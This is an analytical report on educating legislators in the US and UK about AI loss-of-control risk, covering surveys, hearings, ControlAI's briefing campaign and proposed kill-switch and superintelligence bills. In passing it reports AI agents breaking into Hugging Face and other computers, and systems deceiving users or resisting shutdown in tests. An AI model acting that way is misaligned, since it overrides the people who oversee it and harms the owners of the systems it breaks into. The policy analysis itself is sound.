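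In Britain, YouGov questioned 108 members of parliament (MPs) in May 2023. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI and barely 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The second figure measures MPs' confidence in their understanding, which may be high after reading one article and fall as they learn how much is in dispute. The other questions were about jobs, fairness and everyday uses. DIGIT reports, probably from the same survey, that 67% of MPs were uncomfortable about the spread of AI-generated content and 57% were comfortable with AI filtering their email.

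Legislators have since started using AI themselves. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most of the 40 state legislators who replied to an anonymous poll in March 2026 used AI in their work. They were still undecided about how to regulate it and who should do so. Legislators can learn what AI can do by drafting letters with a chatbot, but this doesn't teach them what AI might do if nobody could correct it.

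The most detailed answers about loss of control come from security specialists rather than legislators. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026 on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of them, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had done so for ten years. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of estimates ranged from 15% to 75%.

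While 87% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of AI operating outside human control, only about a quarter saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050. Some were probably thinking of smaller losses of control, such as an AI agent that escapes from a test and is then stopped. More respondents put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats (72%) than humans gradually handing over decisions to AI (39%).

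The think tank drew most attention to the finding that, of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That figure includes people whose two answers were equal, such as someone who expects a 5% risk and would accept a 5% risk.

*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records that Tkeshelashvili, one of the survey's authors, said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median of 33% does not support that claim. The respondents were also unusually engaged with the subject, since more than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey, though the think tank says its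 funders do not determine its conclusions.

### Why officials are hard to survey

Jacobson and her co-authors emailed 7,355 state legislators and heard back from 129 offices, or about 2%. The legislators whose offices replied were similar to state legislators as a whole in sex and length of service, but 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% overall. Nobody can check whether they were also similar in their interest in AI. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the national security survey, said at its launch that the institute had found such people very difficult to reach.

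Legislators' aides often fill in questionnaires for them, and the answers may be the aides' own opinions or guesses at their employer's. Politicians who answer themselves may be guarded, since an opponent could use a leaked reply in an advertisement. Aides also take many of the meetings in Congress. In Britain, by contrast, ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that 126 of the campaign group's first 140 briefings reached parliamentarians in person.

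Counting the legislators who speak publicly about superintelligence or loss of control avoids low response rates, but no independent body seems to publish such a count regularly. A count also wouldn't separate legislators who understand the argument from those who repeat a line. A more informative measure would record whether a legislator can explain how the harm would happen. Lieu can. He writes that the AI system that broke into Hugging Face was not malicious but "just trying to finish its homework", which he finds more alarming than malice. But he has a computer science degree, so his article is not evidence that briefings work.

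### Hearings and roundtables

At a congressional hearing, witnesses read short statements and members take turns questioning them, usually for five minutes each, though many members use the time to make a speech. Roundtables are less structured, and one held by a House Oversight subcommittee on 16 April 2026 shows how many AI-related subjects compete for attention. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news account reproduced by the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes the discussion between members, AI executives, academics and policy experts.

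One member worried about federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots, and another about faked pornography. A third feared that an AI system with scruples might stop the American military from using lethal force. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Of the eight members in the account, only Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked directly whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction".

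Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he did not think AI would kill us, but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network warned that the country could lose its competitive edge. The account quotes nobody explaining how AI might escape control or why it could not, so as far as it shows, Crane heard an expert's conclusion without the reasoning he would need to judge it.

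The choice of witnesses may affect how legislators vote. Jacobson and her co-authors compare two Colorado bills. In 2021, insurers and business groups opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics backed a bill to limit facial recognition, and it won more Republican votes even though its rules were stricter. But the second bill also had fewer opponents and dealt with a different subject, so the academics' support may not explain the difference.

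In an earlier randomised experiment on informing legislators about AI, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a technology policy organisation to send different emails to more than 7,300 state legislators. Emails built around a story or expert information drew more engagement, such as clicks on links, than one that only described the organisation. The stories did at least as well as the expert information. Clicks show interest rather than learning, but a short quiz could be added to test what legislators learned.

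### What a live demonstration teaches

On 22 April 2026, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre invited House members to try AI models that no longer had safeguards. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), members asked the models for help with violent attacks, which ordinary chatbots refuse to give, and got answers within seconds. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "really scary". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, said Congress was "light years behind".

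Committee members said the demonstration gave them new urgency about regulation. It showed them the risk of misuse, in which a model helps anyone who asks but is still under somebody's control. That is nearly the opposite of the danger that campaigners on superintelligence describe, which is a system that resists correction. Stronger safeguards on chatbots would be a sensible response to what the members saw, but they would not necessarily stop such a system.

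Researchers could demonstrate loss of control by showing members a model evading a shutdown in a test. Also showing them the model's instructions and runs in which it complied would help them judge how far the experimenters had staged the result.

### Scientists behind closed doors

Senator Bernie Sanders invited members of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September 2026, and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported beforehand that it would be bipartisan. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) announced the speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Almost everyone who came was a Democrat. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a South Korean report citing NBC News.

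NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that when Hinton was asked afterwards how long Congress had to act, he said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". He argued that AI is now designing better AI and that this will get out of control unless people slow it down. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said only the last few minutes remained for meaningful control over AI agents. Kennedy said Congress should take seriously even a 1% chance of AI becoming an independent species superior to humans.

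These remarks show concern but give little indication of what the briefing added. Nobody surveyed the members beforehand, and those who spent an evening listening to Hinton were probably already worried, like the audience at Harvard. Because it was a briefing rather than a hearing, there was no sworn testimony or public transcript. Outsiders know only what participants told reporters, who prefer striking quotes to careful explanations. However, privacy lets senators ask basic questions without being shown on the news.

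### Games, fellowships and a long report

Simulation exercises let officials experience a crisis instead of just hearing about one. In Intelligence Rising, a British exercise, teams play governments and AI companies. They choose which technologies to pursue and negotiate with one another, and facilitators tell them the consequences. The AI Futures Project runs a similar game in which one player represents the AI systems. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues published lessons from 43 rounds of Intelligence Rising, but these were based on facilitators' observations and did not test what players learned. Players may also mistake the designers' assumptions for findings about the real world. For example, if the rules reward racing to develop AI and make it hard to control, most games will end badly even if the real world works differently.

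Fellowships place people with technical training in legislators' offices, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one since 1973, and TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship focus on technology. Because fellows work in the office, they can explain a bill on the morning of a vote, which a visiting scientist can't do. But critics worry about that closeness. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI, was paying for Horizon fellows in congressional offices that were working on AI. Horizon replied that the offices choose their fellows and direct their work. Even if a funder gives no orders, it can still influence which experts are available for offices to choose.

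Officials can read the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio leads the work, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The report summarises research on what AI can do, the risks and the available safeguards, but it doesn't recommend policies. It treats loss of control as one risk among several and explains that experts disagree about how likely it is, which makes it one of the fairest introductions for politicians.

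Its weakness as a teaching text is its length. The first full edition ran to nearly 300 pages, so busy legislators are likely to read only the summary, or an aide's condensed version of it. There seems to be no published test of what officials learn from the full text or the summary.

### When the person briefing also wants something

Critics object that nearly everyone who teaches politicians about AI is also trying to influence them. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security Committee staff a classified briefing on their new models. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with congressional committees that week. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, was also hosting private roundtables with technology executives. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI were funding opposite sides of the election fight over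 AI rules. Tegmark also briefed legislators on the danger while his institute was campaigning for a prohibition.

The national security specialists shared some of this concern. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they feared the government's dependence on AI companies for expertise could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulators. They also thought the government could not verify what the companies say about their models.

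Campaign donations can help people get meetings with senior officials. In a 2016 study by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members, all of whom were campaign donors. The group mentioned the donations in only some requests, chosen at random. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to take part when they knew they would be meeting donors.

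Garbarino defends the meetings by saying they help the committee identify risks and ask the right questions. That is reasonable, since a company's staff know its unreleased models better than anyone outside it. A committee that refused to meet anyone with an interest would also have to exclude most campaigners and many academics. But his defence is weaker for classified briefings, where rivals and sceptics cannot correct a claim as they can in open hearings.

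Congress could also employ more advisers of its own. It had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does some of the same work. These advisers would still need access to the companies' models, but their jobs would not depend on what they found.

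Legislators' own preferences suggest that academics are the most likely to get a hearing from both parties. Jacobson and her co-authors asked legislators to rank seven sources of advice. Republicans placed private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, but on the ethical and social effects of AI, both parties ranked academics second on average. Even a prominent academic can fail to reach one party, however. Almost no Republicans attended when Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely, was hosted by one of the Senate's best-known left-wingers. Republicans may have been responding more to the host than to Hinton.

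### From alarm to a vote

Giving politicians information can change policy. In a 2021 study, Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Learning about the research raised the chance that a mayor's municipality adopted the letters by ten percentage points. But a mayor can send letters without asking a legislature, and hardly anyone lobbies against the letters. A member of Congress who leaves a briefing convinced that AI is dangerous still needs a bill, allies and time for a vote.

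Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a bill against AI agents escaping human control. He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. This shows that Kennedy was willing to act on his concern, but it gives almost no evidence of how the other 98 senators would have voted.

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate AI Kill Switch Act in the House after the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do either in an emergency. Lieu cites polling in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement, probably from the AI Policy Institute's question about an off switch. Support in Congress may be less firm, because the bill has costs and a specific mechanism, which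 the poll's statement did not.

The timing was also poor. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) noted on 4 September that the Senate was away until the 14th, and the House left to campaign in the same week as Hinton's briefing. By then, party leaders and committee heads had reopened talks on older proposals. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped to take up legislation on catastrophic risks but could not yet tell whether the parties would agree.

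Disagreement within the parties makes such a deal harder to predict. Democrats generally want heavier regulation than Republicans, but Touchberry (2026) found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, while Lieu wants a way to switch off dangerous systems and says he wants America to lead in AI agents. Two legislators can be equally alarmed by the same briefing and still vote differently on both bills.

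## The British campaign of one-to-one briefings

Since late 2024, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, has explained the danger to members of the British Parliament one at a time and then asked each to sign the same public statement. The effect of these briefings is easier to identify than the effect of any one explanation in Congress, whose members hear about superintelligence from many people with different aims.

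### From a cold email to a signature

The campaign has five stages: cold contact, a briefing, a request to sign, a public statement and action in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, who leads it, began by looking for politicians with a known interest in AI. As she explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), this was slow, and writing to everyone else worked better than she expected. She kept writing to people who did not answer, assuming they were busy rather than hostile, and some thanked her for it. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask which colleague to approach next.

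By February 2026 the team had given 140 introductory briefings. According to ControlAI, 42% were for MPs in the House of Commons, 35% for peers in the unelected House of Lords, and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The statement's signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They accept that specialised AI brings benefits but say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI.

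García Martínez found the first few supporters the hardest to win, because they could not point to colleagues who had already given their names. From about ten supporters to 40 or 50, the total rose in proportion to the number of briefings. After that, supporters introduced colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and in her view the message spread faster and faster.

The totals don't quite match that description. Roughly 25 legislators had signed by mid-May 2025, about a third of the 70-odd she had met. The list passed 100 around December, growing by about 11 names a month, and reached 125 on 5 May 2026, growing by about five a month. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at more than 125. Growth may have slowed because the most receptive politicians signed first, or because the staff spent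 the spring on the parliamentary work that followed.

### What legislators knew, and which explanations worked

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians in her first 70 or so briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks such as drafting a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so few offices had anyone to read up on the subject. One aide told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Politicians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive their users or resist shutdown, no engineer has programmed them to. These are a campaigner's impressions rather than survey results, but they fit a 2023 YouGov survey in which MPs reported low confidence in their own understanding.

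She advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction. The listener will ask how, and she thinks a campaigner lacks the standing to answer convincingly. Instead she shows politicians the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and lets them read the signatories' names. She then asks what could worry the people who build this technology, which leads into an explanation of how they build it.

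This order gets a politician's attention, but it gives a one-sided picture of expert opinion. When politicians suspect company heads of hype, García Martínez answers that academics have given the same warning and that some employees were willing to give up valuable shares to speak. Her account includes no answer for a politician who has read Yann LeCun, and it omits how widely researchers' estimates differ.

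She recommends the phrase "AI is grown, not built" for the explanation itself, which sums up how training an AI system differs from programming one. It matters to her that politicians can repeat the phrase to constituents, because legislators are reluctant to take a position they can't explain in their own words. But the phrase supports only one step of the argument, since people can sometimes control what they don't understand. They have bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding their brains, and mostly keep them under control.

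Her other main argument compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. Politicians usually see the point, though talking about bridges can take up the meeting. The comparison gives a good reason to demand proof of safety, but it doesn't specify what that proof would be. Engineers can test a bridge by loading it with several times the weight it will carry, but there is no agreed equivalent for a system cleverer than its testers.

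Some difficulties came from assumptions that politicians did not state until García Martínez pressed them. One said that if a company were developing a dangerous system, its board would stop it, because that is what boards are for. She suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Some people assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers. Others were defeatist, and asked how governments that couldn't remove videos of suicides from the internet were supposed to manage something so powerful. She replies that this is also a reason to act before companies release a technology that nobody can uninvent.

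Another politician stopped her halfway through and said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now brings up practical next steps earlier. Research supports this change by showing that frightening messages work better when they include something people can do.

García Martínez warns that a pleasant meeting means little because politicians are polite, so she judges success by what they do afterwards. Supporters' public remarks are another useful check. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords and leads the campaign there, told Ahmed that companies are racing towards superintelligence despite acknowledging that it could threaten humanity's existence. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, another peer, who may not have had a briefing, recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which the AI does not let anyone pull the plug (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Both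 peers were clearly concerned, but neither explained in these remarks why a real system might resist being shut down. Two remarks are thin evidence, but they suggest that people remember who gave the warning better than they remember the reasoning behind it.

### How 125 signatures compares with other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author evaluated the campaign in 2026 in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI supplied much of the data and had a chance to comment on the draft. The evaluators disclose all this. They conclude that the campaign is among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history, and that more funding for it would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

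By their count, the campaign gained 125 signatories in 16 months. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had nine to 15 employees during this time, about three of whom focused on British legislators. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the cause before a meeting signed after it.

That rate is impressive for a statement containing the word "extinction", but it excludes everyone who ignored or refused the invitation. Politicians who will give a stranger 45 minutes to talk about the dangers of AI are probably easier to persuade than their colleagues. The rate also excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting began. If each of the 160 or so meetings was with a different politician who had not yet signed, 48.5% would be about 78 signatures, so more than 40 of the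 125 probably came in some other way. The evaluators credit only five to ten signatures to the more than 10,000 emails that constituents sent.

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The closest in size and method are Zero Hour, which seeks support for a climate and nature bill, and the People's Pledge, which in 2011 sought a referendum on membership of the European Union. Dividing each campaign's signatures by its staff-years is one way to test the claim of efficiency. A staff-year is one person working full-time on legislators for a year.

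| Campaign | Signatures | Staff-years | Signatures per staff-year | MPs' signatures per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators | About 4 | About 31 | About 12 |
| Zero Hour | 246 legislators, including 192 MPs | 5.5 to 11 | 22 to 45 | 17 to 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 | 17 to 29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 35 to 70 | 6 to 12 | 6 to 12 |
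| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 0.2 to 0.5 | 2,300 to 6,900 | None |

ControlAI's figure of 31 is a good result, but it is in the middle of Zero Hour's range and only just above the top of the People's Pledge's. It also depends on the start date. The evaluators count from December 2024, while García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would lower the figure to about 25.

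ControlAI looks worse in the last column because only about 46 of its signatories were MPs, or 7% of the Commons, and its staff spent most of their time on other legislators. If they spent 42% of their time on MPs, in line with the share of briefings, the figure rises to about 28 and the three small campaigns are again roughly level. Staff numbers are also only a rough measure of a campaign's resources. Zero Hour had about 15 people in total, mostly volunteers, and the People's Pledge had the help of a sympathetic press and a chairman who was a wealthy donor.

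Signatures per staff-year is a flawed measure because it favours campaigns that ask for something easy at a good moment. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign's figure is so high because councillors filled in an online form during the war in Gaza, when an existing network of activists was already pressing them. The measure also leaves out results. The Big Ask used far more staff per signature, but three and a half years after it began, it won the Climate Change Act, the world's first binding national climate law.

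The evaluators chose eight comparison campaigns for variety, and all were well known and relatively successful, so ControlAI deserves credit for matching them. But a comparison with eight hand-picked campaigns is not enough to establish that ControlAI's is among the fastest in recent history. Some of the eight were not collecting similar commitments. Greenpeace's Climate Vote sought pledges from voters, and the anti-poverty charity Results UK counts members of parliamentary groups it has supported over 40 years. None of the eight dealt with a new technology.

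lgonza and the co-author point out that ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and an issue that hardly anyone there had heard of, whereas climate campaigners could build on decades of work. This is their best argument. An unfamiliar issue has advantages too, however. MPs had no party line to break and few had publicly taken the other side. García Martínez also credits events outside the campaign's control, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes, with making some parliamentarians want to know more.

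### What signing costs a backbencher

The evaluators rate ControlAI's request as a high commitment and describe an early day motion as a low one. MPs sign early day motions to show their opinion, and Parliament almost never debates them. The difference is smaller than these labels suggest, because a signature on either is public and neither binds anyone to vote a particular way.

The wording also limits the political risk of signing. Signatories state that eminent people have called the risk of AI killing everyone a global priority, which is a fact, without themselves claiming that this will or might happen. They request only regulation that the government had promised, so Labour MPs could sign without opposing their own party's policy. Backbenchers (MPs without a government or opposition post) can sign freely, while ministers have to support government policy. Peers are not elected, so they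 do not risk losing votes by signing.

The main risk for signatories was ridicule. When ControlAI first showed the statement to aides and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The risk may have been real for the first ten signatories, but the hundredth could point to 99 others, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI whom ControlAI lists among its supporters.

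Signatories can also want different things. Berger told Ahmed that success for her would include formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and "serious and significant investment" in British AI, which the statement does not rule out. So a campaign for a prohibition cannot assume that every signatory would vote for one.

### From signatures to bills

Members of both houses soon raised the subject in debates. In a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, according to the record at Westminster Brief, a speaker warned that without timely regulation it might be too late to get AI back under control, before moving on to data centres' electricity use. The evaluators credit ControlAI with spearheading two Lords debates on superintelligence. ControlAI itself says only that peers raised the threat in two debates in January 2026, one of them specifically about an international moratorium.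 In the debate on 8 January, the peer who mentioned *Ex Machina* urged the government to recognise the extinction threat publicly, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and seek an international prohibition, which is close to ControlAI's programme.

The campaign's first attempt to change the law was narrower. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, proposed new clause 12 (NC12) to a government bill on cyber security. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru sponsored it. The clause would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) limits emergencies to cases where there are reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system used or deployed by a data centre has caused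 or contributed to a compromise of an important network, whether or not the system acted on its own.

The power would therefore have covered a hostile state using AI as well as a system that had escaped control, and Computer Weekly reported both as reasons for creating it. An MP who thought superintelligence was science fiction could still want a way to stop a cyberattack. At the same time, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that the clause defined superintelligence, partly by its ability to escape human oversight, and could have put the term into law for the first time.

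Parliament had not decided on NC12 by early June. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated new clauses to the bill on 16 June. In September, peers asked for a similar power in the Lords, which suggests that the Commons had not added NC12. Industry's reaction was mixed. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a view that Britain would also have to rely less on foreign technology.

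According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the government then rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing the systems elsewhere. That is a fair point about AI that runs abroad, as most of the leading systems do, but a weaker objection to NC12, which proposed a power over data centres in Britain.

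Sobel next sought the prohibition itself, introducing ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. The bill would prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors", meaning the resources and inputs developers might use to build it. Sobel had signed ControlAI's statement and had written in a July article that the country had received "an early warning shot". ControlAI had been inviting any MP to adopt the bill.

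Under the bill, an AI system counts as superintelligence if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This definition avoids arguments about how to measure intelligence, but it covers different systems from the usual one. For example, it might include a system that was brilliant at hacking and poor at everything else. Regulators also might not discover that a system can subvert the authorities until it does so. The power over precursors is meant to deal with this problem, so most of the bill's practical effect would depend on what ministers chose to count as a precursor.

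Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and pursue an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. The letter is better evidence of commitment than the statement, because its signatories asked for a ban rather than for regulation. It had about three-quarters as many signatories as the statement, which 93 people at Westminster had signed by May, so the harder request did not deter most people. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime, which may have made people more willing to sign, and former ministers risk less by signing than people who still hope for promotion.

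### Why the government refused

The government said the bill was not the right approach. At the Labour Party conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train the most advanced language models there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

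Lawyers disputed the second reason. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan overstated the position, because developers may train on material they own or have licensed. A developer who uses other material risks being sued by the copyright holders, which is a civil matter rather than a crime. Narayan's first reason, the shortage of data centres, is true for now, but the government wants more of them, so the shortage is not a dependable safeguard. Neither reason applies to a superintelligent system that a company builds abroad and runs in Britain, which the bill would also prohibit.

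Even without the government's opposition, the bill had poor prospects. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that private members' bills, which come from individual members rather than the government, very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. Parliament scheduled the next debate on Sobel's bill for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further, but such bills are a way to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers.

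Ministers did make a smaller move on 19 October, when the government proposed its own amendment to the cyber security bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. By 30 November Burnham was telling MPs that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

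ControlAI may have contributed to this change, but nobody can say how much. It had briefed the prime minister's office and kept raising the subject with MPs. The government might have done the same without ControlAI, because AI agents had attacked government bodies in several countries and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for an AI bill on other grounds.

### Whom ministers meet

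British ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations. In the lists from October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI with industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The department responsible for AI held 314, or about five a week.

Comparing industry's 530 meetings with ControlAI's one is misleading, as the evaluators partly acknowledge. ControlAI chose to brief backbenchers and peers, so it was not competing for most of those meetings, and the industry figure combines more than 50 organisations. Ministers' work also includes meeting companies about matters such as new data centres, and the companies may not mention safety rules. A fairer comparison is between industry and everyone else at the responsible department, where industry had 8.7 times as many meetings. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone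 had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside industry had 28 in total. These figures exclude informal contacts, special advisers' meetings and MPs' own meetings, so nobody knows how many backbenchers the companies have briefed.

This imbalance matters because the government controls most of the Commons timetable. Backbenchers can ask questions, force a debate and embarrass a minister, but they can rarely pass a law that the cabinet opposes. A campaign could sign up half of all backbenchers and still fail if the people who decide what reaches a vote hear mainly from the other side.

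### Whether to say "extinction"

Some advocates think campaigners should speak plainly about extinction, while others would start with nearer-term harms and modest requests. ControlAI is the best-known British group taking the first approach.

The first argument for speaking plainly is that people signed a statement containing the word, despite a prediction that nobody would. García Martínez argues that people who believe humanity could die out help nobody by hiding that belief. She also thinks politicians notice when a campaigner tells each party something different, and she gives every party the same message. In her experience, a politician's background in computing or interest in other coordination problems affects a meeting more than their party does.

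There is also a practical argument that rules won by talking about jobs or chatbots would not stop a company from building a system it cannot control. Legislators also need to know how large the feared harm is before deciding what is reasonable to give up to prevent it, and those who have heard only about cyberattacks have no reason to consider a ban.

People who favour moderation can point to a vote in March 2026, when the Lords defied the government by 203 to 148 to make it illegal to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it, as de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. Baroness Kidron, who proposed the amendment, cited tests in which eight out of ten chatbots were willing to help plan shootings, and told peers that this was not a dystopian future. More than four times as many peers voted for her amendment as had signed ControlAI's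 statement by May. Extinction also came last among the themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested on the American public.

Moderates can also argue that modest laws build the capacity that stricter ones would need. A government that can inspect AI companies and investigate accidents will be better placed to recognise a dangerous system than one that has a ban but no inspectors. Moderates can add that politicians who sign a warning of extinction and then see several years pass without catastrophe may not listen to the next warning. Breese describes the victims of present harms as competing with future catastrophe for legislators' attention, and helping those victims is worthwhile whatever happens with superintelligence.

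The British record does not settle the argument, partly because ControlAI has used some of both approaches. It described the danger bluntly but asked for something mild, and it relied on Nobel laureates and company heads to make the frightening claims. It concentrated on asking politicians for a prohibition only after they had signed a call for regulation. NC12 likewise included superintelligence in a proposal about cyber emergencies. A campaign can decide how plainly to describe the danger separately from how much to ask for, and ControlAI's early success came from combining a severe warning with an easy request.

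That success is good evidence that a campaign can use the word "extinction" and still recruit legislators. It is not evidence that the word helps, because ControlAI never offered a milder statement to a similar group. The government rejected both the ban and the lesser request, a shutdown power. When ministers did act, they chose powers to investigate security incidents, which is closer to what moderates ask for. But they did so after a summer in which AI systems had broken into other people's computers, and after campaigners had spent nearly two years warning of something worse.

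## Joining supporters across parties and countries

Even if Parliament had passed the British bill, companies in California or China could still have built superintelligence. Campaigners for a prohibition therefore need support from governments in several countries. They also need support from more than one party in each country, because otherwise the next government could repeal the law.

### How support is supposed to spread

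Andrea Miotti (2026), the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, says that preventing superintelligence requires countries to act together, since one country's restraint achieves little if others keep developing it. ControlAI therefore briefs legislators in several countries, expecting support in one parliament to make the subject respectable in the next. It hopes that once enough governments take superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war, they will ban it at home and negotiate an agreement like those against the spread of nuclear weapons, with inspections, monitoring and sanctions.

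The claim that a ban in one country would not be enough rests more on reasoning than on evidence, and it applies more strongly to Britain than to the United States. An American ban would stop most of the leading companies, at least on American soil, and their Chinese rivals would still need time to catch up.

Whether governments would stop developing superintelligence together depends on whether they think they could control it. If two governments both expect it to escape its builder's control, neither gains anything by winning the race, so each would rather stop, provided it can check that the other has stopped too. But if one thinks it could control the system, it may prefer to continue whatever the other does, and inspections alone won't change its mind. This is why Miotti emphasizes awareness, arguing that countries will not accept the burdens of a prohibition without "genuine understanding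 and conviction".

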